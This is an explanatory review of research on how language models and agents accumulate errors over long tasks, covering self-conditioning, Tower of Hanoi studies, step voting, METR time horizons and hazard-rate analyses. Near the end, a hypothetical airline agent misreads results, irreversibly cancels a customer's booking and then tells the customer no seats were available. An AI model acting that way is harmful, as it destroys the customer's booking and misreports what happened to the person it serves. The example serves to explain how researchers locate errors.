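The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. If half of the runs contain a mistake by turn 15, the average accuracy is about 95.5% per turn, so first-turn accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy over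 the rest of the run.

Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even though the smaller ones were already almost perfect on the first turn. The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while doing something else.

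### Planted errors

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. This could have been because the history was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. This effect shrank as models got larger. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But their accuracy fell as the researchers planted more errors in the history. Greater size did not prevent self-conditioning and may have made it worse.

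Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. Training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way. A series of correct examples therefore makes another correct answer likely, but a series of wrong totals may make another wrong total likely. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, including unhelpful ones.

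Qwen3 models did not self-condition in thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The set-up also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, which may have led them to work on each turn afresh. Their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, so errors in those answers had less chance to affect later ones.

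Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse after a history with errors, so such reasoning is not enough by itself to prevent the decline. But the researchers kept the earlier reasoning in the history, because the models stopped reasoning when it was removed. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of a history without earlier reasoning.

Hiding all but the most recent turns kept Gemma3 12B accurate for longer, and shorter windows worked better. This is possible because the latest total contains all the information from earlier turns that the next step requires, which is rarely true of a software project. Asking models to recheck their total at every turn had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns but then ran out of space for text sooner, and Qwen3 models in thinking mode sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

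Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' annotations of failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. In a typical case, an agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. These figures are rough because they rest on a reading of the annotations, and an agent may also repeat an action because it cannot find a better one.

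### How many steps a model can do in one reply

In another test, the model received a whole list of words at once and had to reply with the total. The researchers looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The table gives results for four thinking models from 2025. The last column gives the error rate that would produce 80% success if errors were independent and any single error made the total wrong.

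| Model | Steps in one reply at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A thinking model can correct itself before it replies, so the last column describes errors that remain in the final answer. GPT-5's 2,176 steps are hard to reconcile with the idea that token-by-token generation soon goes wrong, since the model must have written many more tokens than that if it worked through the list in writing.

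Adding a list is also a somewhat easy test, because a network can in principle add many numbers in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with multiplication of 2 × 2 matrices, which they regard as harder to do in parallel. Without written reasoning, models could not multiply even two matrices correctly, and reasoning again helped a lot.

A model's performance depends on how the steps are divided into turns, even when the total number of steps is the same. When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns than with a few long ones. Gemma3 12B did best at these two extremes and badly in between.

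### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Researchers also disagreed about whether language models fail at long Tower of Hanoi puzzles because of poor execution or poor reasoning. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

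In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked thinking models to write out complete solutions to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and accuracy then dropped to zero. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues argued that these results revealed a basic limit on how such models reason.

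The first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks (about 15% of the way through) and around move 100 with ten (about 10%). A model with a 1% chance of error at every move would also make its first error at about move 100 on average, and it would solve the ten-disk puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts. The positions of the first errors therefore do not show that early moves are harder than late ones.

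However, a constant error rate does not fit all of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The error rate per move seems to vary irregularly with the size of the puzzle, although with 25 attempts per size, some of the variation could be due to chance.

*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of such a failure by a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on a seven-disk puzzle. The model made 22 correct moves and then tried to move disk 5. The shortest solution moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move, so move 23 broke a pattern that the model had followed from the start. The model then made more invalid moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the full solution takes 127.

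In a reply to Shojaee and colleagues, much of it written by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen argues that the models reached the limit on output length or stopped early to stay within it. A move takes about ten tokens, so the full list of moves for a puzzle with 13 or more disks does not fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens. The models failed on puzzles with far fewer disks, but Lawsen cites a replication in which models wrote that they were cutting the list short to save space.

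Output limits may explain some of the low scores, but they don't explain an error at move 40 or 100 well, because a hundred moves take only about 1,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also describes the original failures as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences, which differ from a correct list of moves that ends too soon. Shojaee and colleagues later revised their paper and removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

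Lawsen's strongest evidence, which concerns planning, is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models were highly accurate when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. Together, these results suggest that the models knew a correct procedure but could not follow it reliably for hundreds of moves, and Sinha and colleagues interpret the dispute the same way. The program is weaker evidence of a general ability to plan because, as Shojaee and colleagues note, standard solutions to this puzzle were probably in the training data.

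Randomness in choosing tokens was not the main cause either. A model normally picks each token at random, favoring likelier ones, so a long output will sometimes include an unlikely token. When Shojaee and colleagues switched off this randomness in DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with the randomness on. This counts against the simplest form of LeCun's argument, in which long outputs fail because of independent random errors.

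River Crossing, another puzzle in the study, probably needs a different explanation. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together. Lawsen pointed out that the versions with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues withdrew them. But the models also did badly with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In this puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could go wrong after about four moves. Four moves are too few for small execution errors to add up, so the model probably did not have a correct plan. Shojaee and colleagues suggest it had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

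### A million steps without an error

If a model knows the procedure and fails only in carrying it out, checking every step should prevent the failure. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

Each move was a separate request to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a thinking mode. The request contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a simple procedure. If the smallest disk had not just moved, the model was to move it one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move of another disk. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next request. Since no request contained the full history, the model could not pick up a pattern of mistakes from it.

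For every move, the system collected separate answers, or votes, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. To see how well this works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that all wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, which gives

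chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99, the odds in favour of the right move are 99^k to 1. The chance of a flawless run is the chance of getting one move right raised to the power of 1,048,575, the number of moves.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in the run | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
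| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four increases the average number of votes per move from about 3.1 to 4.1. Each extra vote of lead cuts the error rate about 99-fold, so the lead needed grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

The method depends on splitting the task into very small pieces. If each request covered 1,000 moves, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct at 99% accuracy per move, and the system would take a very long time to collect matching correct answers.

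Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the run finished without a single error. The chance of this was higher than the 34% in the table because gpt-4.1-mini was right more than 99% of the time. When its replies were short, its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, and at that rate a lead of three gives about a 99.9% chance of a flawless run. The system also discarded replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Such replies often came from muddled reasoning, and about 10% of replies longer than 700 tokens were wrong.

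A few lines of ordinary code can solve this puzzle, as the researchers acknowledge. They were testing whether a system of language models can carry out a very long procedure, and they supplied both the procedure and its division into steps. For most tasks people want to automate, such a division must first be found, and it may not exist.

### Votes that share a mistake

The calculation assumes that each vote has an independent chance of being right. Suppose instead that a model is always wrong on 1% of the moves and always right on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but voting can't correct its errors because every vote on those moves repeats the same mistake. The run would contain about 10,486 wrong moves, no matter how large a lead in votes the system required.

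One wrong step in a million is enough to make the whole run fail. Where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, extra votes make that error more likely. If it gives that answer 60% of the time at some move, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the wrong answer 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it 98% of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves to see whether it would repeat its mistakes. It got no move wrong both times. But at an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would contain about ten errors, and if errors were independent, only about one such pair of runs in a hundred would have errors on the same move. Even if these overlaps were 50 times as common, the researchers would probably have seen none or one.

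The full run was a better test of whether errors were independent. If they were, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. When long and badly formatted replies were included, both votes were wrong on many more moves. Discarding those replies reduced the number of these double errors, and that reduction seems to have mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

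The hardest case was move 10,241, which took 18 votes to decide. If votes were independent and right 99% of the time, practically no move would need that many, even in a run of a million moves. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong replies the model treated the bottom disk of one peg as the top one. It then placed disk 13 on that peg, which was illegal because disk 2 was on top. The new disk appeared at one end of the list in some of these replies and at the other end in others, so the system counted them as different answers. Splitting the wrong votes probably helped the right answer win.

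Voting helped much less on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. At each turn, they sampled enough short answers from Gemma3 12B to match the token count of one answer with written reasoning, then took the most common. Accuracy improved only slightly and remained well below that of written reasoning. When a turn contained two words, the model rarely found the right total without reasoning, and voting helps little when most votes are wrong. All the votes also followed the same history, so earlier mistakes could affect every one. In the Tower of Hanoi run, each vote included written reasoning and no long history. These differences probably explain the contrasting results, but the studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to know which mattered most.

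### Hard steps

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied a puzzle in which voting on single steps does fail. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with an empty cell between the two colours. The player must swap the colours by sliding checkers forward into the empty cell or jumping them over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution has (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 195 for n = 13. In each request, the model received the current board and a winning strategy and had to return one move.

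Pushkin and Abbé sampled repeated answers at every move to see where errors occurred. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini, an OpenAI thinking model, had an error rate of at most 8% at any move. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right at most moves, but from n = 12 onwards it was wrong more than half the time at a few moves. GPT-5.2, a newer model, was also wrong more than half the time at some moves at n = 15. Voting usually selects the wrong answer at these moves, and a system that handles each move in isolation cannot correct it later.

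In most of these errors, the model chose a correct move and then miscopied the board. At its hardest moves, o4-mini tended to leave out one R from a long row of Rs, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a B to a long row of Bs. Disks in the Tower of Hanoi have different numbers, which makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they did not test this. The hard moves varied between models, so combining votes from several models might prevent some of the errors.

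The paper's own method, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), first samples several independent single-move answers from the model. If they all agree, it accepts the move. If they disagree, it has the model generate eight moves at a time, starting both from the current position and from the previous one. It rejects sequences that contradict the moves already made and counts each remaining sequence as a vote on the current move, until one answer leads by three votes.

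A model can get a hard move right more often if it starts a move or two earlier. In an example with n = 15, GPT-5.2 got move 63 right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started at move 62, and every time when it started at move 61. When it started at move 62, it also got that move right 74% of the time, so its errors on move 63 seem to have carried over from move 62. If so, rejecting attempts that got move 62 wrong would leave almost only correct answers for move 63.

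The table shows how often LEAD solved the whole puzzle before and after Pushkin and Abbé removed one of LEAD's parts.

| Version | o4-mini, n = 11 | o4-mini, n = 12 | o4-mini, n = 13 | GPT-5.2, n = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 56% | 76% | 100% |
| Without looking several moves ahead | 100% | 32% | 28% | 32% |
| Without votes from the previous position | 96% | 4% | 0% | 60% |

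Strict one-move requests to o4-mini failed beyond n = 11, even with voting. LEAD did better but used about 7 million tokens per attempt for n = 13, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves. LEAD also accepts a wrong move if all of the initial answers agree on it. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 that the researchers had to raise the number of initial answers to 70 per move.

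LEAD also shows that a model's own history can improve its accuracy. Wrong totals in the history made the models tested by Sinha and colleagues less accurate, but when GPT-5.2 got the first move of an eight-move sequence right, it usually got the rest right too. Deleting the history keeps old mistakes from affecting later steps, but it also removes this benefit.

These experiments differ in whether errors come early or late. When a request contains only the current board, the model has no record of how many moves came before, so its error rate can change only because some boards are harder than others. For GPT-5.2, two of the hardest moves at n = 13 were moves 16 and 17 of 195. In the running-total task, every step is about equally hard and only the history changes, and models without a thinking mode made errors more often at later steps.

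## Success rates of AI agents on tasks of different lengths

METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, because the steps in repairing software can't be counted as easily as those in a puzzle. Its public data contain tens of thousands of agent runs on tasks that take people from a second to more than a day. Researchers have used these data to study whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

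### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. The method has three steps:

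1. Skilled professionals attempt each task. Its length, t, is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.
2. An agent attempts each task about eight times, and each run counts as a pass or a fail.
3. The researchers fit a curve to the agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The curve passes 50% at length h, the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. In general, the 80% time horizon is h × 4^(−1/β).

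A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also leaves out work that splits into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

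The human completion times are rough. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the tasks in the current suite have no valid measured time, so METR uses an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%. But the trend is more trustworthy than any single value, because the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues put at about seven months since 2019, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

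### Measurements up to November 2026

METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of them. The estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and from 289 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger suite was nearly saturated.

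In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, so few results show where a strong agent's success drops to 50%, and the estimate depends heavily on the curve's slope, β, at shorter lengths. METR put Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. A curve through that point would reach 50% at about 12 hours if β were 1 and at about 22 hours if β were 0.7.

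Newer tasks may raise this ceiling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents another round of results, which METR published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the update, models were still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

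Results on any such suite may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI to argue that agents at these companies can handle only much shorter tasks than METR's figures suggest. Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, than on other tasks of the same length.

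### Ord's half-life hypothesis

The half-life that Ord proposed in May 2025 offers a simple explanation for why success falls with length. If a task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and the hazard rate per minute of human work is constant, the agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the good fit of this exponential curve as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, since an agent that could repair a failed subtask would not fail the whole task because of it.

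The hypothesis predicts that every agent's 80% time horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50% time horizon, because three stretches of work that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed about 51% of the time. Ord's curve has one adjustable number per agent and METR's has two, but Ord judged that they fit about equally well.

The table compares METR's estimates for three agents with this prediction. The last column gives the 50% time horizon calculated from the 80% horizon, assuming a constant hazard.

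| Agent | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Ratio | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 47 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 24 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 | 9 h 38 min |

Ord considered the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent, to be within the margin of error. The ratios for the two newer agents are far smaller than 0.32. But both time horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the ratio is only another way to express β, which is uncertain. For Mythos Preview, the implied 9 hours 38 minutes lies inside the confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

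For Opus 4.5, the ratio depends heavily on how the curve is fitted. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted the same type of curve to METR's public data with a somewhat different procedure. On the original suite, Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was 132 minutes instead of 289, and the slope implies a ratio of about 0.25. On the larger suite, the ratio is about 0.18. Zhao's 15 fits for the strongest agents on the two suites imply ratios from 0.10 to 0.29. All are below 0.32, which suggests that success does fall more gradually with length than Ord's first model predicts, but 0.09 probably exaggerates the difference.

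### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's change of mind

A Weibull curve allows the hazard to change with time:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale, and the shape parameter κ determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, rises if κ > 1 and falls if κ < 1. With κ = 0.6, for example, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of the hazard one hour in.

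Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January 2026 and updated the analysis in February to include Claude Opus 4.5. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that the shape parameter κ was significantly below 1 for every model and typically about 0.6. Zhao quotes a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. The value for people was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard at all times but a similar κ to older ones.

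In February 2026, Ord concluded from these results that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on, because every model departed from a constant hazard in the same direction. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number almost always fits better.

Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like κ than other agents, because the ratio of 0.09 between its two time horizons corresponds to a κ of about 0.48. He was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was instead close to his estimates for the other agents. Ord suggests that the data for any single model may be too noisy to explain this.

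Hamilton also found that METR's curve fitted slightly better overall than the Weibull curve. The choice of curve matters little near the 50% time horizon but a lot at high reliability. The table shows three curves for an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours.

| Curve | 80% time horizon | 99% time horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 min | 1 min 44 s | 6% |
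| METR's curve, β = 1 | 30 min | 1 min 13 s | 20% |
| Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | 18 min | 6 s | 20% |

The last two curves give the same success rate on eight-hour tasks, but they differ twelvefold in the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time. Ord reports a twentyfold difference using the values Hamilton fitted. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he regards 99% time horizons as deeply uncertain.

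METR does not report a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For example, if a scoring mistake made one in a hundred short tasks impossible to pass, even a perfect agent could not succeed on more than 99% of them.

### Why a falling curve does not show safer runs

METR's data record only whether each whole task passed or failed, not when the run went wrong. The estimated hazard at minute 60 therefore comes from comparing success on hour-long tasks with success on slightly longer ones, which are different tasks. For this reason, a κ below 1 does not show that agents become safer as a run goes on, though this could be true. An agent that misreads its instructions goes wrong at the start, and one that understands the software after an hour may have fewer chances to err afterwards.

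Tasks that take less than a minute are single actions, while longer ones require the agent to work through a problem with tools. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between these two groups.

Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily with task length outside this range. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If success hardly falls between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a survival analysis will give a low hazard between minutes 2 and 30, even if agents are no less likely to err in those minutes than in the first two.

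Mixing easy and hard tasks creates a selection effect that can also make a constant hazard appear to fall. This can happen, for example, when an agent starts 500 runs on tasks with a hazard of 10% per step and 500 on tasks with a hazard of 1% per step.

| Steps completed | Runs left on hard tasks | Runs left on easy tasks | Average hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
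| 10 | 174 | 452 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 61 | 409 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 3 | 303 | 1.1% |

The average hazard falls from 5.5% to 2.2% after 20 steps, though no run has become safer.

The same thing happens if researchers only record success rates on tasks of different lengths. In this example, the agent succeeds on 77% of 5-step tasks and 31% of 50-step tasks. A Weibull curve through these two points has a κ of 0.66, within the range Hamilton found for agents. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard and varied more widely in difficulty, and the fitted κ was 0.53.

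Ord noted in 2025 that mixing people of different ability could likewise make the human hazard appear to fall. People succeeded on about half of tasks that took 1.5 hours and on more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, compared with about 6% expected under a constant hazard. The low human κ of 0.37 may therefore partly reflect the variety of people and tasks, and doesn't establish that people correct their mistakes better than agents do.

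Zhao proves that the problem is general. Whenever β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce METR's curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. Both kinds of mixture can also reproduce a Weibull curve with κ below 1. Measuring either curve more precisely would not rule out these explanations.

### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on the same task, which helps separate differences between tasks from changes within them. Zhao's method relies on the fact that, under a constant hazard, a second run of a 20-step task is exactly as risky as 20 more steps in the first run. The chance that two runs of a 20-step task both succeed therefore equals the chance that one run of a 40-step task succeeds. In the mixed example above, both chances are 34%. If the outcomes of the two runs were unrelated, the chance that both succeed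 would be only 22%, the square of the 47% success rate of single runs.

To see how the hazard changes within tasks, we can measure how many times longer a task must be for one run's success rate to fall to the chance that two runs at the original length both succeed. This ratio is 2 if the hazard is constant. If the hazard falls, the ratio is more than 2, because later steps are safer than earlier ones. If the hazard rises, the ratio is less than 2.

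METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. As a rough check, if it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, one run would succeed 50% of the time and two runs of the same task would both succeed 42% of the time. On METR's curve with β = 1, success drops from 50% to 42% when tasks become 1.4 times as long, which points to a rising hazard.

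Zhao's full analysis gives similar numbers. For the five strongest agents on the original suite, the factor was between 1.18 and 1.35, and all five 95% confidence intervals were below 2. No agent on either suite had an interval entirely above 2 in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence. Zhao also cites a 2026 study by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four out of four attempts. That length was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% time horizon, whereas constant hazards would make it four times shorter.

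The results for the larger suite were less consistent. Most of the strongest agents again had intervals below 2 when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times.

These results are evidence against agents becoming less likely to fail as a run goes on, but they rest on several assumptions. One is that runs of the same task are independent once we know how difficult the task is for the agent. If a server fault spoils several runs that METR started together, their outcomes agree more often and the hazard appears to rise. Zhao guarded against this by comparing runs from different batches, which is how the figures for the five agents above were calculated. These comparisons would not detect a fault that affected every batch. Another assumption is that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

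The hardest assumption to justify is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR has not tested agents on the same task at two lengths, so its data cannot confirm this. Without that assumption, a factor below 2 means only that, across different tasks, failure becomes likely faster than in proportion to the time the tasks take humans. Longer tasks may demand skills that the agent lacks.

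Suppose an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. Two runs on the same task then both succeed exactly as often as one does, so the factor is 1, and Zhao's method would give an extremely steep rise in hazard. But the agent might fail a task because it doesn't know a particular programming tool, regardless of how long it has been working. METR's data partly fit this pattern. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, which Zhao cites, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

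Zhao's paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, though Zhao reports checking the proofs and results. The conclusion that METR's curve cannot establish a falling hazard within tasks is easier to trust than the evidence for a rising hazard, because it follows from simple arithmetic in the selection example.

### Data that would separate the explanations

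The most direct test is to run an agent on the same task at several lengths, for instance stopping some runs after ten parts and others after twenty. If the agent gets through ten parts 60% of the time and the hazard is constant, it should get through twenty 36% of the time. A higher rate would mean that the hazard falls, and a lower rate that it rises. The later parts must be as difficult as the earlier ones, which researchers could ensure by shuffling the order where the task allows it. Tasks like the running totals of Sinha and colleagues come close to this, and the self-conditioning they found there predicts a rising hazard.

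Zhao proposes running an agent repeatedly on tasks of each length and deliberately inserting errors into some of the runs. The inserted errors would show how often the agent recovers and whether one mistake makes the next more likely. A test that only compares results on whole tasks cannot distinguish an agent that makes few mistakes from one that makes many and repairs them.

Another approach is to record when each run goes wrong. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records the timing of a different event, a claim by the agent that ends the episode. Episodes last at most 20 steps, and the paper estimates the chance of such a claim at each step among the agents that have not yet made one. For a software agent, the event would be its first error, which someone would have to find by reading the run. Each task would still need several runs, because pooling first errors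 from easy and hard tasks would bring back the selection effect.

Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. If researchers plotted errors against the number of operations, operations 21 to 80 would come only from runs that had already gone wrong, so the agent would appear to get worse with time. Researchers could avoid this by measuring progress through the task instead, such as how many of its required parts the agent has reached.

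## Annotated records of agent runs: where the first error falls

In step-level annotation, a person or a language model reads the record of a run and marks individual steps as right or wrong. Unlike a pass rate, this can show when the run went wrong and whether the agent repaired any of the damage.

Suppose an airline's agent has to move a customer's flight to Tuesday:

1. It looks up the booking.
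2. It searches for flights on Thursday.
3. It notices the wrong date and searches for Tuesday.
4. It misreads the results and concludes that the Tuesday flight is full.
5. It cancels the booking, which it cannot undo.
6. It tells the customer that no seats were available.

The *first error* is step 2, and step 3 is a *recovery*. The *decisive error* is the one that settled the outcome, which could be step 4 or step 5. A perfect agent that took over after step 4 would reread the results and book the flight, so by that standard the decisive error is step 5. But if this agent nearly always cancels once it believes a flight is full, the outcome was effectively settled at step 4. Researchers have used both standards, and the choice affects whether agents seem to fail early or late.

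### Collections of labelled runs

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 agent runs in which experts labeled all 8,509 agent steps. Five language models attempted the same 200 tasks, drawn from HotpotQA (questions that require several facts), GAIA (research on the web), BFCL (tool use over several turns) and τ²-Bench (customer service). Two experts independently marked each step as correct, neutral or wrong, and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. The experts could see labels suggested by three language models, which may have raised agreement. A separate group without these suggestions matched the original labels on 84% of steps in 100 runs.

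Many first errors in HotpotQA and GAIA came at step 1, often because the agent misformatted a tool call or had no workable search plan. First errors in τ²-Bench tended to come later, when agents broke a policy or misunderstood a new customer request. But failed runs averaged only 5.2 agent steps in HotpotQA, compared with 15.8 in τ²-Bench, so a first error at step 1 is less surprising in HotpotQA.

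Under the labelling rule, every step that depends on an earlier error also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. The share of wrong steps can therefore rise during a run even if the agent makes no new mistakes. The position of the first error is a better guide to when agents make mistakes because this rule does not affect it.

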